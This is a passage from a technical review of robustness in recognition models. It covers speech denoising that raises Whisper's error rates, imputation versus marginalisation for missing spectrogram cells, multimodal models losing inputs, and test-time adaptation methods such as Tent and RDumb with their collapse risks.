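Chondhekar and colleagues controlled the noise more carefully. They added hospital background noise, short bursts such as slamming doors, or white noise to 500 mock medical consultations, then applied MetricGAN+. They measured errors with a WER that treats "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same. The table shows this WER in per cent for noise at 10 dB.

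| Recogniser | Background noise, original | Background noise, denoised | Short bursts, original | Short bursts, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8 | 25.8 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Parakeet 1.1B | 10.9 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 13.3 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

Denoising made the results worse for every recogniser in every condition, 40 comparisons in all. In the strongest white noise, it added 35 points to Whisper's error rate and 47 to Gemini's. Even on recordings with no added noise, it added 1.3 to 3.2 points. The researchers work for EkaCare, which makes Parrotlet-a, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour noisy recordings over denoised ones.

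Whisper's error rate was 6.5% with barely audible background noise (50 dB) and 8.8% with louder noise (10 dB). Removing the noise perfectly could therefore have lowered the error rate by only about two points, whereas the denoiser raised it by 17. Each study tested only one denoiser, and neither denoiser had been trained with a recogniser, so the studies don't show that every denoiser is harmful.

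Denoising seems to harm recognition mainly by introducing artefacts, distortions that were in neither the speech nor the noise. A denoiser may cut off a faint "f" along with the hiss around it, or leave short warbling tones. *How Bad Are Artifacts?* (2022) splits the error in a cleaned recording into leftover noise and artefacts, and a follow-up by the same group finds that artefacts do more harm. This makes sense for a recogniser like Whisper, whose training data contain plenty of street noise but probably few recordings that have passed through the denoiser in use. Cleaning can therefore replace noise that was common in training with distortions that were rare.

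### When cleaning helps

If artefacts are the problem, a simple remedy is to mix some of the original recording back in. *How does end-to-end speech recognition training impact speech enhancement artifacts?* (2023) gives the formula as

mixed signal = (1 − w) × cleaned signal + w × original signal

where w is between 0 and 1. The original contains speech and noise but no artefacts, so the mixture has more noise and relatively weaker artefacts. Suppose a denoiser improves a recording from 0 to 20 dB but adds artefacts 10 dB below the speech. With w at 0.5, the speech keeps its full strength and the artefacts fall to half their amplitude, 16 dB below the speech. The noise returns to a little over half its original amplitude, for an SNR of about 5 dB. *How Bad Are Artifacts?* proves that adding the original back always improves the ratio of speech to artefacts, as long as the cleaned and original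 signals are positively correlated.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the recogniser, but the results so far are good. In *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024), a roughly equal mixture of the original and cleaned signals gave a lower WER than either alone, with one talker and with several. *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends* (2026) reports the same benefit for Whisper, the recogniser that did so badly above. A small network chose the mixture, which lowered WER for the tiny, medium and large versions without changing Whisper. The improvement also held on real noisy recordings, although the network had trained on artificial mixtures. *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR* (2026) needs no such training and sets the weight from an estimate of how intelligible the speech is.

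Another approach is to train the denoiser and the recogniser together, so that the denoiser is penalised for errors in the transcript rather than for sound a listener would dislike. Like mixing, this tends to leave more noise in the signal but fewer artefacts. *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a jointly trained system called IRIS as state of the art, while ordinary denoisers helped only some of the recognisers in its tests. The paper's own method does the cleaning at a later stage. Its recogniser converts sound into codes from a fixed list, and a network trained on noisy speech predicts the codes that clean speech would have produced. This method gave the best results in noise, perhaps because a code from a fixed list cannot contain a warble.

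Cleaning is also more promising when the cleaning program has information that the recogniser lacks. A beamformer has the signals from other microphones, and an echo canceller in a smart speaker has the music that the speaker is playing, which it can subtract from the microphone's signal. Islam and colleagues cite a neural echo canceller, trained with the help of a recogniser, that reduced WER by up to 57% compared with conventional signal processing. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out this gain, because the cleaned signal draws on more than the one recording.

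### What decides the choice

If engineers can change the recogniser and have recordings from the place where it will work, training on those recordings is usually better than cleaning the input. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) compares the two approaches for people whose speech is unclear because they have poor control of the muscles involved. Denoising helped an unmodified Whisper recognise single words. Training Whisper further on such speech helped far more, and denoising then generally added nothing.

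However, that training made Whisper substantially worse at typical speech in one of the two collections. Rusak and colleagues avoided a similar loss in image recognition by keeping half of the training images clean. A company that adapts a recogniser to factory noise should likewise include quiet recordings in both the training and test data.

If the recogniser is a commercial service that only its provider can change, the user can only clean the input. It is worth measuring how much the noise reduces accuracy before buying a remedy. With a close microphone in a clinic, noise may reduce accuracy by two points, and a denoiser can easily make that loss worse. With a microphone across a noisy room, where leading systems had an average WER of 41%, there is much more room for improvement, and adding a second microphone is safer than using a stronger denoiser.

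Some operators already clean their input without having chosen to, because computers often apply noise suppression to the microphone by default to help human listeners. This default prompted the study by Chondhekar and colleagues. An operator can check how it affects recognition by transcribing the same conversations with and without suppression and comparing the errors. If people also need to hear the recording, the software can play them the cleaned version and send the original to the recogniser.

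## What can a model do when part of its input is missing?

When part of its input is missing, a recognition system can fill the gap with an estimate (imputation) or average its answer over everything the missing part could have been (marginalisation). Researchers developed both methods for speech partly covered by noise, and similar ideas underlie later methods for handling the loss of a camera, lidar or microphone. Marginalisation is usually safer, because a single estimate leaves out the uncertainty about the missing part. A neural network can learn to marginalise by training on examples with inputs removed. More elaborate methods have shown little reliable advantage over simple ones in fair tests.

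### Gaps inside one signal

A slamming door or a second voice covers some parts of a spectrogram and leaves others almost untouched. Missing-feature recognition uses this by dividing the spectrogram into cells, each covering one frequency band for a moment, and separating the cells where the target speech dominates from the rest. The standard account is *Robust automatic speech recognition with missing and unreliable acoustic data* (Cooke, Green and colleagues, 2001). The same four researchers had already published the main formulas in *State Based Imputation of Missing Data for Robust Speech Recognition* (Josifovski, Cooke and colleagues, 1999).

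The program first needs a mask, a grid that marks each cell as reliable or unreliable. Josifovski and colleagues estimated the noise in each band from the first tenth of a second of each recording. They subtracted this estimate from every cell and marked a cell unreliable if the result was negative. A stricter version also rejected any cell whose estimated speech had less than half the power of the mixture. For example, if a cell has an amplitude of 10 and the noise estimate is 4, the speech estimate is 6. Power is the square of amplitude, so the speech has a power of 36, less than half the mixture's 100, and the program rejects the cell.

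Speech recognisers of that period stored a distribution f(x|S) for each speech sound S, which gives the likelihood of every combination x of cell values. Let xᵣ be the reliable cells and xᵤ the unreliable ones. Marginalisation scores each sound by

f(xᵣ|S) = ∫ f(xᵣ, xᵤ|S) dxᵤ

which adds up the likelihood over every value the unreliable cells could have had. If the cells vary independently within a sound, this is the same as leaving the unreliable ones out. Imputation instead puts in one value, usually the average given the reliable cells,

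x̂ᵤ = E[xᵤ|xᵣ, S]

and then scores f(xᵣ, x̂ᵤ|S) as if the spectrogram were complete.

This example shows how imputation can go wrong. A recogniser must choose between two equally common sounds, A and B, using two cells, and noise covers the second. In that cell, sound A has a lot of energy for some speakers and very little for others, while sound B nearly always has a medium amount.

| Sound | Likelihood of the reliable cell | Missing cell low | Missing cell medium | Missing cell high |
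|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The average level of the missing cell is medium for both sounds, so imputation fills in "medium". Sound A then scores 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 and sound B scores 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24, so the recogniser chooses B, giving it a probability of 80%. Marginalisation instead adds up the probabilities of the three levels, which total 1 for each sound. The scores are then 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, so the recogniser chooses A, giving it a probability of 67%. Imputation fails because A's average level is one it rarely has.

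Averaging over the three levels also gives 67%. Given the reliable cell, the levels happen to be equally likely, and the probability of A would be 90%, 20% or 90% depending on the level. A program can therefore marginalise by filling the gap several times with different plausible values and averaging the answers.

A noisy cell still carries some information, because the energy of the hidden speech must lie between zero and the total energy observed, as the speech research project RESPITE pointed out in its *Annual Report 1999*. If the total in the second cell is low, the speech energy there must be low too. A then scores 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 and B scores 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, which raises the probability of A to 90%.

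Josifovski and colleagues tested these methods on 240 strings of spoken digits in factory noise. Plain marginalisation and imputation did about equally well. Marginalisation with bounds did better, and the advantage was clear with the stricter mask. Where almost no cells were reliable, the versions without bounds inserted digits that nobody had said. The bounded version usually recognised silence there, because the bounds can rule out louder speech but not near-silence. The mask was a weak point because subtraction alone marked much unreliable data as reliable.

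*Robust ASR based on clean speech models* (Barker, Cooke and Green, 2001) reports that missing-data techniques improved a recogniser trained only on clean speech by 65% on a standard test of noisy digits. The recogniser then performed comparably to an ordinary one trained on noisy speech, while needing few assumptions about the noise. *Handling Missing and Unreliable Information in Speech Recognition* (Green, Barker and colleagues, 2001) reports better results with a soft mask, which treats doubtful cells as partly reliable.

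In the doctoral thesis *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition with Missing and Unreliable Data* (2002), Josifovski argued that matching training conditions to the conditions of use was becoming less workable, because everyday places contain too many unpredictable sounds. Developers have since made much progress with that approach anyway, using training sets as large and varied as Whisper's. The original formulas integrate f(x|S), so they don't apply to these networks, which estimate p(y|x) directly and contain no f(x|S).

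### Learning from masked examples

A network can learn marginalisation without calculating an integral. Suppose engineers hide the second cell in 1,000 training examples of sound A and 1,000 of sound B. The reliable cell will have the value in the table in about 600 of the A examples and 300 of the B examples. The network minimises its average penalty on these examples by giving A a probability of 67%, the same answer as before. SpecAugment, which blanks out stripes of the spectrogram in training, works on this principle. The result is correct only if the gaps in training are unrelated to the answer, or related to it in the same way as the gaps that occur in use.

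In masked pretraining, engineers hide parts of unlabelled recordings or pictures and train the network to predict the hidden parts from the rest. Wav2Vec2 learned from speech this way, by picking the right description of each hidden moment from a set that also included wrong ones. It learned which sounds tend to occur together, and engineers then trained it further on transcribed speech.

Masked pretraining is closer to imputation, because the network predicts the missing input rather than the answer. Engineers usually keep the learned features and discard the part that makes the predictions, so nothing fills the gaps when the system is in use. During pretraining, the network also receives a placeholder for each hidden part of the input. Noise or a dead microphone comes with no placeholder, so masked pretraining alone does not prepare a recogniser for either.

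### What each input contributes

When a whole modality is lost, the model can use only the information in the remaining inputs. An audio-visual speech recogniser combines a microphone with video of the speaker's lips. The lips close for both "pill" and "bill", so the video does not show which word was said in the earlier pharmacy example. But it does show the difference between "pill" and "till", which noise may mask in the audio. A camera-lidar detector that loses its camera can still measure how far away an object is, but it cannot detect whether a traffic light is red. If it loses the lidar instead, it can still detect the light's colour but has to estimate distances from the image.

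Emotion recognition systems often use words, voice and face, and researchers have measured their accuracy with every combination of these inputs. *State-Anchored Complete-View Distillation for Robust Conversational Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two sets of dialogue: IEMOCAP, performed by actors in a laboratory, and MELD, from the television series Friends. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the paper's method, CoRe-KD, and of IMDer, a 2023 method that generates missing inputs.

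| Available inputs | IMDer, IEMOCAP | CoRe-KD, IEMOCAP | IMDer, MELD | CoRe-KD, MELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 47.1 | 57.9 | 35.0 | 49.8 |
| Face | 36.8 | 40.4 | 35.0 | 48.4 |
| Words | 65.6 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| Voice and face | 50.2 | 61.1 | 35.0 | 50.2 |
| Words and voice | 67.4 | 73.8 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| Words and face | 67.1 | 68.6 | 66.5 | 68.7 |
| All three | 68.2 | 74.7 | 66.5 | 68.9 |

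Either method's score falls by about a point or less when the face is missing, but by 13 to 32 points when the words are missing. On MELD, IMDer was almost exactly as accurate with words alone as with all three inputs, and without words its accuracy was the same whichever other inputs it had, so the voice and face seem to have had no influence on its answers. CoRe-KD's results without words are worse than they look, because about 48% of the lines in the MELD test are neutral, and a program that always answered "neutral" would score about 48%.

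### Why extra inputs can make a model worse

A model trained on several inputs can do worse when one is missing than a model trained without that input. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* tested this by training nine combinations of networks on text and pictures together for each of three tasks, which were spotting hateful memes, judging whether a picture supports a statement, and classifying chest X-rays with their reports. In 26 of the 27 cases, the model scored lower without the picture than a similar model trained on text alone. Removing the picture lowered F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, by an average of 4.7 points and by as much as 20.3.

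The toy speech detector shows how this can happen. Suppose the microphone provides two independent clues, loudness and pitch, each with an error rate of 16% alone. A model trained only on sound learns to combine them and has an error rate of 8%. Now add a camera, which has an error rate of 2.3% alone. A model that uses the camera and loudness has an error rate of 1.3%, and adding pitch lowers it only to 0.7%. Because pitch helps so little during training, the model may not learn to use it. If the camera then fails, the model has only loudness left and its error rate is 16%, twice that of the model trained only on sound.

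Designs that mix text and pictures more thoroughly tend to lose more accuracy when the pictures are missing. This was generally true of cross-attention, in which each part of the text draws on relevant parts of the picture. The researchers traced the problem to the layers where text and picture meet. Every layer responds most strongly to certain patterns in its input, which can be represented as directions in space. The more these directions differed between the model trained on both inputs and the text-only model, the more accuracy the model trained on both lost without pictures, with a correlation of 0.91. In the worst case, the directions differed by an average of 16 degrees in one of the layers where text and picture meet, and by 2 degrees in the final classifier.

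To test whether the angles matter, the researchers turned the directions in one layer part of the way back towards those of the text-only model. Where the loss was worst, this recovered 8.1 of the 20.3 points and lowered the score by only 0.1 points when the picture was present. In BLIP-2, a vision-language model, it recovered almost nothing. The angles therefore seem to be part of the cause in some designs and only a symptom in others.

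Replacing a missing input with zeros, the usual way of marking it as absent, adds to the damage. *MERP* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a six-layer fusion network on complete recordings of words, voice and face, and then replaced two of the three with zeros. The zeroed positions received 1.17 times an even share of the network's attention in the first layer and 1.60 times in the sixth. Each layer thus mixed more of the empty input into the remaining evidence. An attention mask can prevent this by blocking the network from drawing on positions marked as absent.

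### Training with inputs removed

Modality dropout extends masked training to whole inputs. For an audio-visual recogniser, engineers might show both inputs in half of the training examples, only the sound in a quarter and only the video in a quarter. The training penalty is then

average penalty = 0.5 × L(sound and video) + 0.25 × L(sound) + 0.25 × L(video)

where L is the average penalty with the inputs in brackets. The network has to learn a usable answer for each combination. In the toy detector, pitch becomes worth learning because the camera is absent in a quarter of the examples. A camera-lidar detector has to learn to judge distance from pictures, which it could otherwise leave to the lidar.

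The evidence for this simple method is good. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* tested a version that trains the network on each example with and without its picture. On the task of judging statements, this training raised the cross-attention model's score without pictures by 13.6 points, to 79.9, and lowered its score with pictures by 0.9 points. The paper's own geometric edit reached 74.4 without pictures. In BLIP-2, the training recovered 4.4 points and the edit recovered none. The edit is useful mainly when retraining the model is impractical, or when even a small loss on complete input is unacceptable.

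A model can score well without the picture without its answers being good. Nobody can tell whether a picture supports a statement if they can't see it, so a high score suggests that the wording of the statements gives away some of the answers.

Another simple option for operators with only two inputs is to keep a separate model for each and, if one input fails, switch to the model for the other. This soon becomes impractical as inputs are added, because three inputs have seven combinations and 23 have more than eight million.

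### Reconstructing or replacing the missing input

ShaSpec, a method from 2023, separates the information that inputs share from the information that only one provides. Each input passes through a shared encoder, trained to produce similar features for every modality, and a specific encoder, trained to produce features that can be used to identify the modality. If an input is missing, ShaSpec substitutes the average of the shared features from the remaining inputs. In a camera-lidar detector, the shared features might describe a car-sized object on the left. The camera's specific features would include the object's colour, which can't be recovered from the lidar features if the camera fails.

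SMIL (2021) was designed for data sets in which most training examples lack an input. It estimates the missing features as a weighted mixture of typical features taken from the few complete examples. Zhao and colleagues describe SMIL as combining this reconstruction with Bayesian meta-learning, a kind of training that adjusts the reconstruction according to how well the classifier learns from it. IMDer generates missing features with a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes the randomness step by step, guided by the inputs that are present.

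A method that generates the missing input from the others can't add evidence about the right answer, because the data processing inequality applies as it does to denoising. It can only supply the kind of input the fusion network was trained on. Pan and colleagues add that the other inputs don't fully determine the missing one, since someone can say the same words with many different facial expressions and tones of voice. If the generator picks one possibility, the network may treat that guess as an observation. In a car, for example, a generated lidar scan might show a plausible empty road where a pedestrian is standing.

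Pan and colleagues therefore avoid recreating the raw input. They first train a "teacher" network on complete data, then train a "student" network on incomplete data to match the teacher's outputs and internal features. In *CyIN*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) do rebuild the missing input, but as a compressed set of features that keeps mainly what is relevant to the task. They say that most earlier methods gave up some accuracy on complete inputs to do better on incomplete ones, and designed CyIN to avoid that trade-off.

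### Weighting inputs by reliability

Many faults weaken an input without removing it. A fusion program can then give each input a weight that reflects its reliability. If input m gives an estimate μₘ with a typical error of σₘ, the combined estimate is

μ = Σ κₘμₘ ÷ Σ κₘ, where κₘ = 1/σₘ²

A missing input has a weight of zero and drops out of both sums. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a pedestrian as 24 metres, with a typical error of 4 metres, and a lidar measures it as 20 metres, with a typical error of 0.5 metres. The weights are 0.0625 and 4, and the combined distance is 20.1 metres. Without the lidar, the estimate is 24 metres, and the camera's typical error shows that it is rough. Pan and colleagues use the same rule for features inside their network, with an extra 1 in the denominator that keeps the result stable when few inputs are available.

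How the sensors are weighted can determine whether a second one helps. The table gives the toy speech detector's percentage error rates in a quiet room and with interference at 0 dB in the microphone.

| Inputs | Quiet room | Noisy microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | 2.3 | 19 |
| Camera | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both, with equal weights | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| Both, weighted by reliability | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A detector that gives a noisy microphone and a camera equal weight does worse than one that uses the camera alone. If it correctly gives the camera five times as much weight, adding the microphone helps a little.

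It is hard to know how reliable each input is. A network that estimates its own typical error can misjudge it, particularly for faults that were absent from its training data. A single reliability score per input may also be too crude. When Zhao and colleagues removed the same inputs from every clip, predictions for some emotions switched between present and absent more often than for others, by 11 to 19 percentage points. A lidar in fog may likewise be reliable for a car ten metres away and useless for one at a hundred.

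### How the methods compare

Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, reimplemented 19 methods for combining modalities and compared them on nine data sets with 2 to 23 modalities. Their baseline, SimBaMM, has one encoder per modality and a transformer that combines the results, using an attention mask to exclude missing modalities. They tuned every method and never put the same person in both the training and test data. No method reliably beat the baseline. The most successful one had about a 30% probability of being more than one percentage point better than the baseline and a 67% probability of being practically equal to it.

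Rheude and colleagues deliberately removed inputs from only one data set, which contains blood tests, chest X-rays and heart recordings from about 10,000 cases. On this data set, ShaSpec, IMDer and a third method performed about as well as the baseline at every rate of missing data. With complete data, IMDer took 203 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with 15 seconds for the baseline.

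This is fairly weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because the task was hard for all of them. Even with complete data, IMDer scored 0.62 and the baseline 0.65, where guessing would again score 0.5, so a better method would be hard to detect. The tuning also started from settings that suited the baseline. The results still show that published claims of superiority need checking. None of the papers that Rheude and colleagues surveyed had used systematic tuning or significance tests. One method had outperformed its rivals partly because its developers used the test data to choose the best version, and it no longer did so in a fair comparison.

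SMIL did no better in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*. When pictures were missing, it scored 5.9 points higher than a plain placeholder at judging statements, but about one point lower on both memes and X-rays. SMIL's developers designed it for a different problem, so these results don't show that it fails at its original purpose.

In MissMAC-Bench, Lin and colleagues tested 27 methods for recognizing sentiment and emotion in video clips. Developers could not use advance knowledge of which inputs would be missing, and a single trained model had to handle every combination of missing inputs. When inputs disappeared at random, methods that generate the missing inputs and methods that adapt to their absence had the best and steadiest average results. When the same inputs were always missing, methods that align the features of complete and incomplete examples gave more balanced results.

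Scores differed much more between inputs than between most methods. On one set of film reviews, nearly every method scored above 80 for telling positive from negative when it had only the words, but none scored above 60 with only voice and face. Four methods scored exactly 42.3 with voice and face, apparently because they gave every clip the same answer. Using a larger language model often widened the gap between inputs. With one, the score of a method called ALMT rose from 85.2 to 89.5 on words alone but fell from 42.3 to 35.3 on voice and face.

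Results for the same method also vary between research teams. Given only voice and face data from MELD, IMDer had an accuracy of 46.7% in MissMAC-Bench and 35.0% in tests by Pan and colleagues. The teams extracted features from the recordings differently. The gap of nearly 12 points is much larger than most improvements that researchers report for new methods.

### Why tests are easier than real faults

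Most tests remove inputs at random. MissMAC-Bench's random tests, for example, always leave at least one input. Real faults often have a shared cause. Heavy snow can blind both a camera and a lidar, and a loose power cable can switch off both. If each sensor is out 1% of the time and the faults are independent, both are out 0.01% of the time. If half of each sensor's faults have a cause that disables both, both are out about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Lin and colleagues say their benchmark does not yet test correlated faults.

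The same problem arises within a single signal. Neighbouring cells of a spectrogram are similar, so if a test deletes cells at random, a model can infer most of the missing ones from those that remain. A slammed door removes a whole block of cells, leaving fewer neighbours from which to infer them.

Tests also usually mark which inputs are missing, but nothing marks the input from a frozen camera, like the one in the toy example. Reliability weighting doesn't solve this by itself. If the lidar in the earlier example freezes on an old reading of 40 metres and still reports a typical error of 0.5 metres, the combined distance is 39.8 metres, although the camera's estimate of 24 metres is close to the truth. Modern benchmarks supply a perfect mask, but the missing-feature researchers of the 1990s had to work out their masks from the noisy signal and found that hard.

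Pan and colleagues' training partly addresses this problem. They replace the voice or face in some clips with one from a clip that has a different emotion, keeping the original words and label, without marking the change for the network. The network learns to rely less on inputs that conflict with the words. This would not help if the words were wrong, and a camera-lidar detector has no input that engineers can always trust as the words are trusted here.

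A third advantage comes from training on complete data. Rheude and colleagues found that IMDer's public code starts its missing-data experiments from a model already trained on the same data set with nothing missing. Whether this is unfair depends on the use. Complete training data are realistic for a carmaker, which can record thousands of hours with every sensor working, but a hospital cannot go back and record the hearts of patients who never had the test. To imitate the hospital, Rheude and colleagues decided once, before training, which inputs each patient lacked. If the missing inputs were chosen again in each round, the network would eventually be trained on all of them.

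Knowing how often inputs will be missing can help too. Two of the methods in MissMAC-Bench need this information, so Lin and colleagues exempted them from the rule against using it. One of them, CPM-Net, had the highest accuracy on IEMOCAP when two thirds of the inputs were removed. It reached 52.2%, 4.5 points ahead of the next method, but had no such lead on the other data sets.

An engineer can make a test more realistic without new algorithms. For a camera-lidar detector, the engineer can freeze, delay and disconnect the sensors, separately and together, without flagging the faults to the software. The engineer then needs to run a camera-only and a lidar-only detector under the same faults and compare the results. If the combined detector does worse than the one that uses only the working sensor, adding the faulty sensor has made detection less reliable under that fault.

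## Can a model adapt itself to changing data while in use?

A deployed model can keep adjusting itself using the inputs it receives, without being given the right answers, a method called test-time adaptation. This can recover much of the accuracy lost to noise and blur, and it works best when inputs arrive in large batches with a good mixture of classes. But without the right answers, the model has no way to check whether a change helped, so small errors can build up over a long stream until it gives nearly the same answer to every input.

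### Recomputing normalisation statistics

The simplest method leaves the network's learned weights alone. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put each internal feature on a standard scale. If a feature has the value x, the layer outputs

y = γ × (x − μ) ÷ σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's average and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. Normally μ and σ keep the values they had on the training data. The adapted version calculates them afresh from each incoming batch.

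Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in clear images, and fog lowers these to 1 and 0.5. A value of 1.5 in fog is then one standard deviation above the mean. Normalizing it as (x − μ) ÷ σ with the clear-image statistics gives −0.5, so the later layers receive a below-average value. Using the fog statistics gives +1, as it would for the same scene in clear air.

The method assumes that each batch is a fair sample. In the toy speech detector, subtracting the average of recent scores would cancel the air conditioner's effect. But if someone talks without a pause in a quiet room, the average is about +1, and subtracting it makes the device miss half the speech. Small batches are risky too, because the average of four scores is typically off by about 0.56, more than the 0.5 that the air conditioner adds. With a batch of one, the subtraction always gives zero.

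With large, mixed batches, the gains can be big. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested a network trained on clean pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The test covered all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 pictures for each, in batches of 200. Recomputing the statistics raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 85.6%. The gain was 26 points for noise but less than five for weather, where the original network made fewer mistakes.

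### Tent

Tent, a widely used method from 2021, recomputes the same statistics and also adjusts γ and β. For each batch it takes one small step that lowers the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how undecided they are:

L = −(1/B) × Σᵢ Σ꜀ p(c|xᵢ) ln p(c|xᵢ)

Here B is the number of inputs xᵢ in the batch, and c runs over the classes. The entropy is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 100%, and highest when it gives every class the same probability. Calculating it does not require the correct answers.

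Suppose a model choosing between "cat" and "dog" gives "cat" a probability p of 0.6, so the entropy is 0.673. The model calculates p from a score z as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z is 0.405. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −p(1 − p)z, or −0.097, so raising z lowers the entropy. One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 raises z to 0.503 and p to 0.62, and after ten such steps p is 0.90. The added confidence is justified if the picture shows a cat, but if it shows a dog, the updates have made the mistake worse.

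In a real network, Tent changes z only through γ and β. Every picture passes through the same γ and β, so a step that strengthens the prediction "cat" for one picture can strengthen it for others too.

In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average, only 1.1 more than recomputing the statistics. Its extra steps helped most in the hardest condition, the strongest impulse noise (scattered specks). Accuracy there was 27.1% for the original network, 63.7% after recomputation and 67.0% with Tent.

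Adaptation made accuracy slightly worse in six or seven of the 75 conditions, depending on the method. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the original network was already right at least 90% of the time. With the mildest change in brightness, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and recomputation by 0.8. Adaptation could therefore make a camera that usually works in good conditions slightly less accurate on most days, but much more accurate on the few days when conditions are poor.

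### How adaptation goes wrong

Two risks grow with the length of the stream, according to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). One is error accumulation, in which a wrong prediction changes the weights and the changed model makes more wrong predictions, which change the weights further. The other is forgetting, the loss of what the model learned from its original training data. Either can end in collapse. Low entropy does not rule out collapse, because a collapsed model that answers "cat" to every picture with full confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible.

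Small batches make collapse more likely because a few unusual pictures can determine a whole step. Long runs of one class also make it more likely, because step after step pushes the model towards the same answer. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the effect of such runs on Tent with ImageNet-C. Tent raised accuracy by 14.7 points when the classes were evenly mixed. With long runs, it lowered accuracy by 12.7 points and gave no improvement on any of the 15 corruptions. Such runs are common in real video, where a parked van may stay in view for thousands of frames.

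### Safeguards

CoTTA (2022) keeps two copies of the model, a "student" that learns quickly and a "teacher" that is a slow average of the student's weights:

teacher ← m × teacher + (1 − m) × student

If m is 0.999, a bad update to the student moves the teacher by only a thousandth as much. The teacher labels several altered versions of each input, and the student learns from the average of those pseudo-labels. CoTTA also restores some randomly chosen weights to their original values at every step. If it restored 1% each time, about half of the weights would have been restored at least once after 69 steps.

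EATA (2022) does not learn from inputs whose predictions have high entropy, because these are often wrong, or from inputs whose predictions resemble earlier ones, because these would add little. It also penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the original task. SAR (2023) has a similar filter for unreliable predictions and looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. It restores the model when the loss falls so low that collapse seems likely. RDumb (2023) selects inputs as EATA does, but uses a much cruder safeguard. It restores all the original weights at fixed intervals, typically every 1,000 steps.

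A filter can also be so strict that adaptation stops. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, EATA's accuracy differed from that of plain recomputation by an average of only 0.09 points, probably because they set EATA to skip any prediction whose cosine similarity to the average of earlier ones was above 0.05. With ten equally common classes, an average that gives each class the same probability has a similarity of 0.32 to even a fully confident prediction, so the filter would reject almost everything. With 1,000 classes the similarity is 0.03, and confident predictions would pass. The result is therefore weak evidence against EATA with suitable settings.

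### Short streams and long ones

Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested for collapse by running each method for 256 batches without restoring any weights, cycling through six corruptions at the highest severity. None collapsed. Tent did slightly better when Gaussian noise returned, scoring 76.4% compared with 74.4% the first time.

Results on a benchmark called CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions) are much less encouraging. The RDumb paper introduced CCC to expose collapse, using streams of a million or more ImageNet pictures in which one corruption gradually gives way to another. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tests many methods on it with a ResNet-50. The table gives their accuracy in per cent at CCC's three difficulty levels. ETA is EATA without the penalty for changing important weights.

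| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| ETA with RDumb's resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with Lim and colleagues' resets | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

On the hard streams, ETA and EATA did worse than the model they started from. Lim and colleagues tracked ten equally common classes on these streams. ETA predicted a range of classes at first but later never predicted any of those ten. CoTTA did worse than the starting model on the easy and medium streams too, although low accuracy alone does not prove that a model has collapsed.

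These results differ partly because the streams differ in length. The accuracies that Guha Majumdar and Saha report for the 256-batch stream are, after rounding, multiples of 1/2,048, which suggests 64 pictures per batch and about 16,400 in all. A million-picture stream would be about 60 times as long. RDumb would not have reached its first reset within 256 batches.

The data were also easier. Without adaptation, the CIFAR network still averaged 56% accuracy at the highest severity, while accuracy was 17% on the medium CCC streams and 1% on the hard ones. Far more of the predictions that Tent reinforced were therefore correct.

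Finally, of the three methods in the short test, only Tent was at real risk of collapsing. Recomputing statistics carries no learned changes from one batch to the next, and EATA's strict filter made it behave almost the same way. Overall, the evidence suggests that entropy-based adaptation is fairly safe for short periods in which the model is usually right, and unsafe for long periods in which it is usually wrong.

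### When and where to reset

Because RDumb resets the model on a fixed timetable, a reset may discard useful changes or come long after the model has collapsed. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) instead restores the original weights when the entropy of a prediction is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its recent average. On nine medium CCC streams of a million pictures each, average accuracy was 16.8% without adaptation, 41.6% with RDumb and 44.2% with RDumb++. The advantage over RDumb was 5.7 points when the corruptions changed quickly and only 0.5 when they changed slowly.

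The average advantage of 2.6 points is uncertain. Mishra compared thresholds on the benchmark used to measure it, which favours the new method. The version of RDumb in Lim and colleagues' tests also scored 2.2 points lower than the one in Mishra's, a difference almost as large as the new method's advantage.

Lim and colleagues watch for a loss of variety in the answers. They average the model's raw class scores over a batch, convert the result into probabilities p̂, and calculate

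C = Σ꜀ p̂꜀ ln p̂꜀

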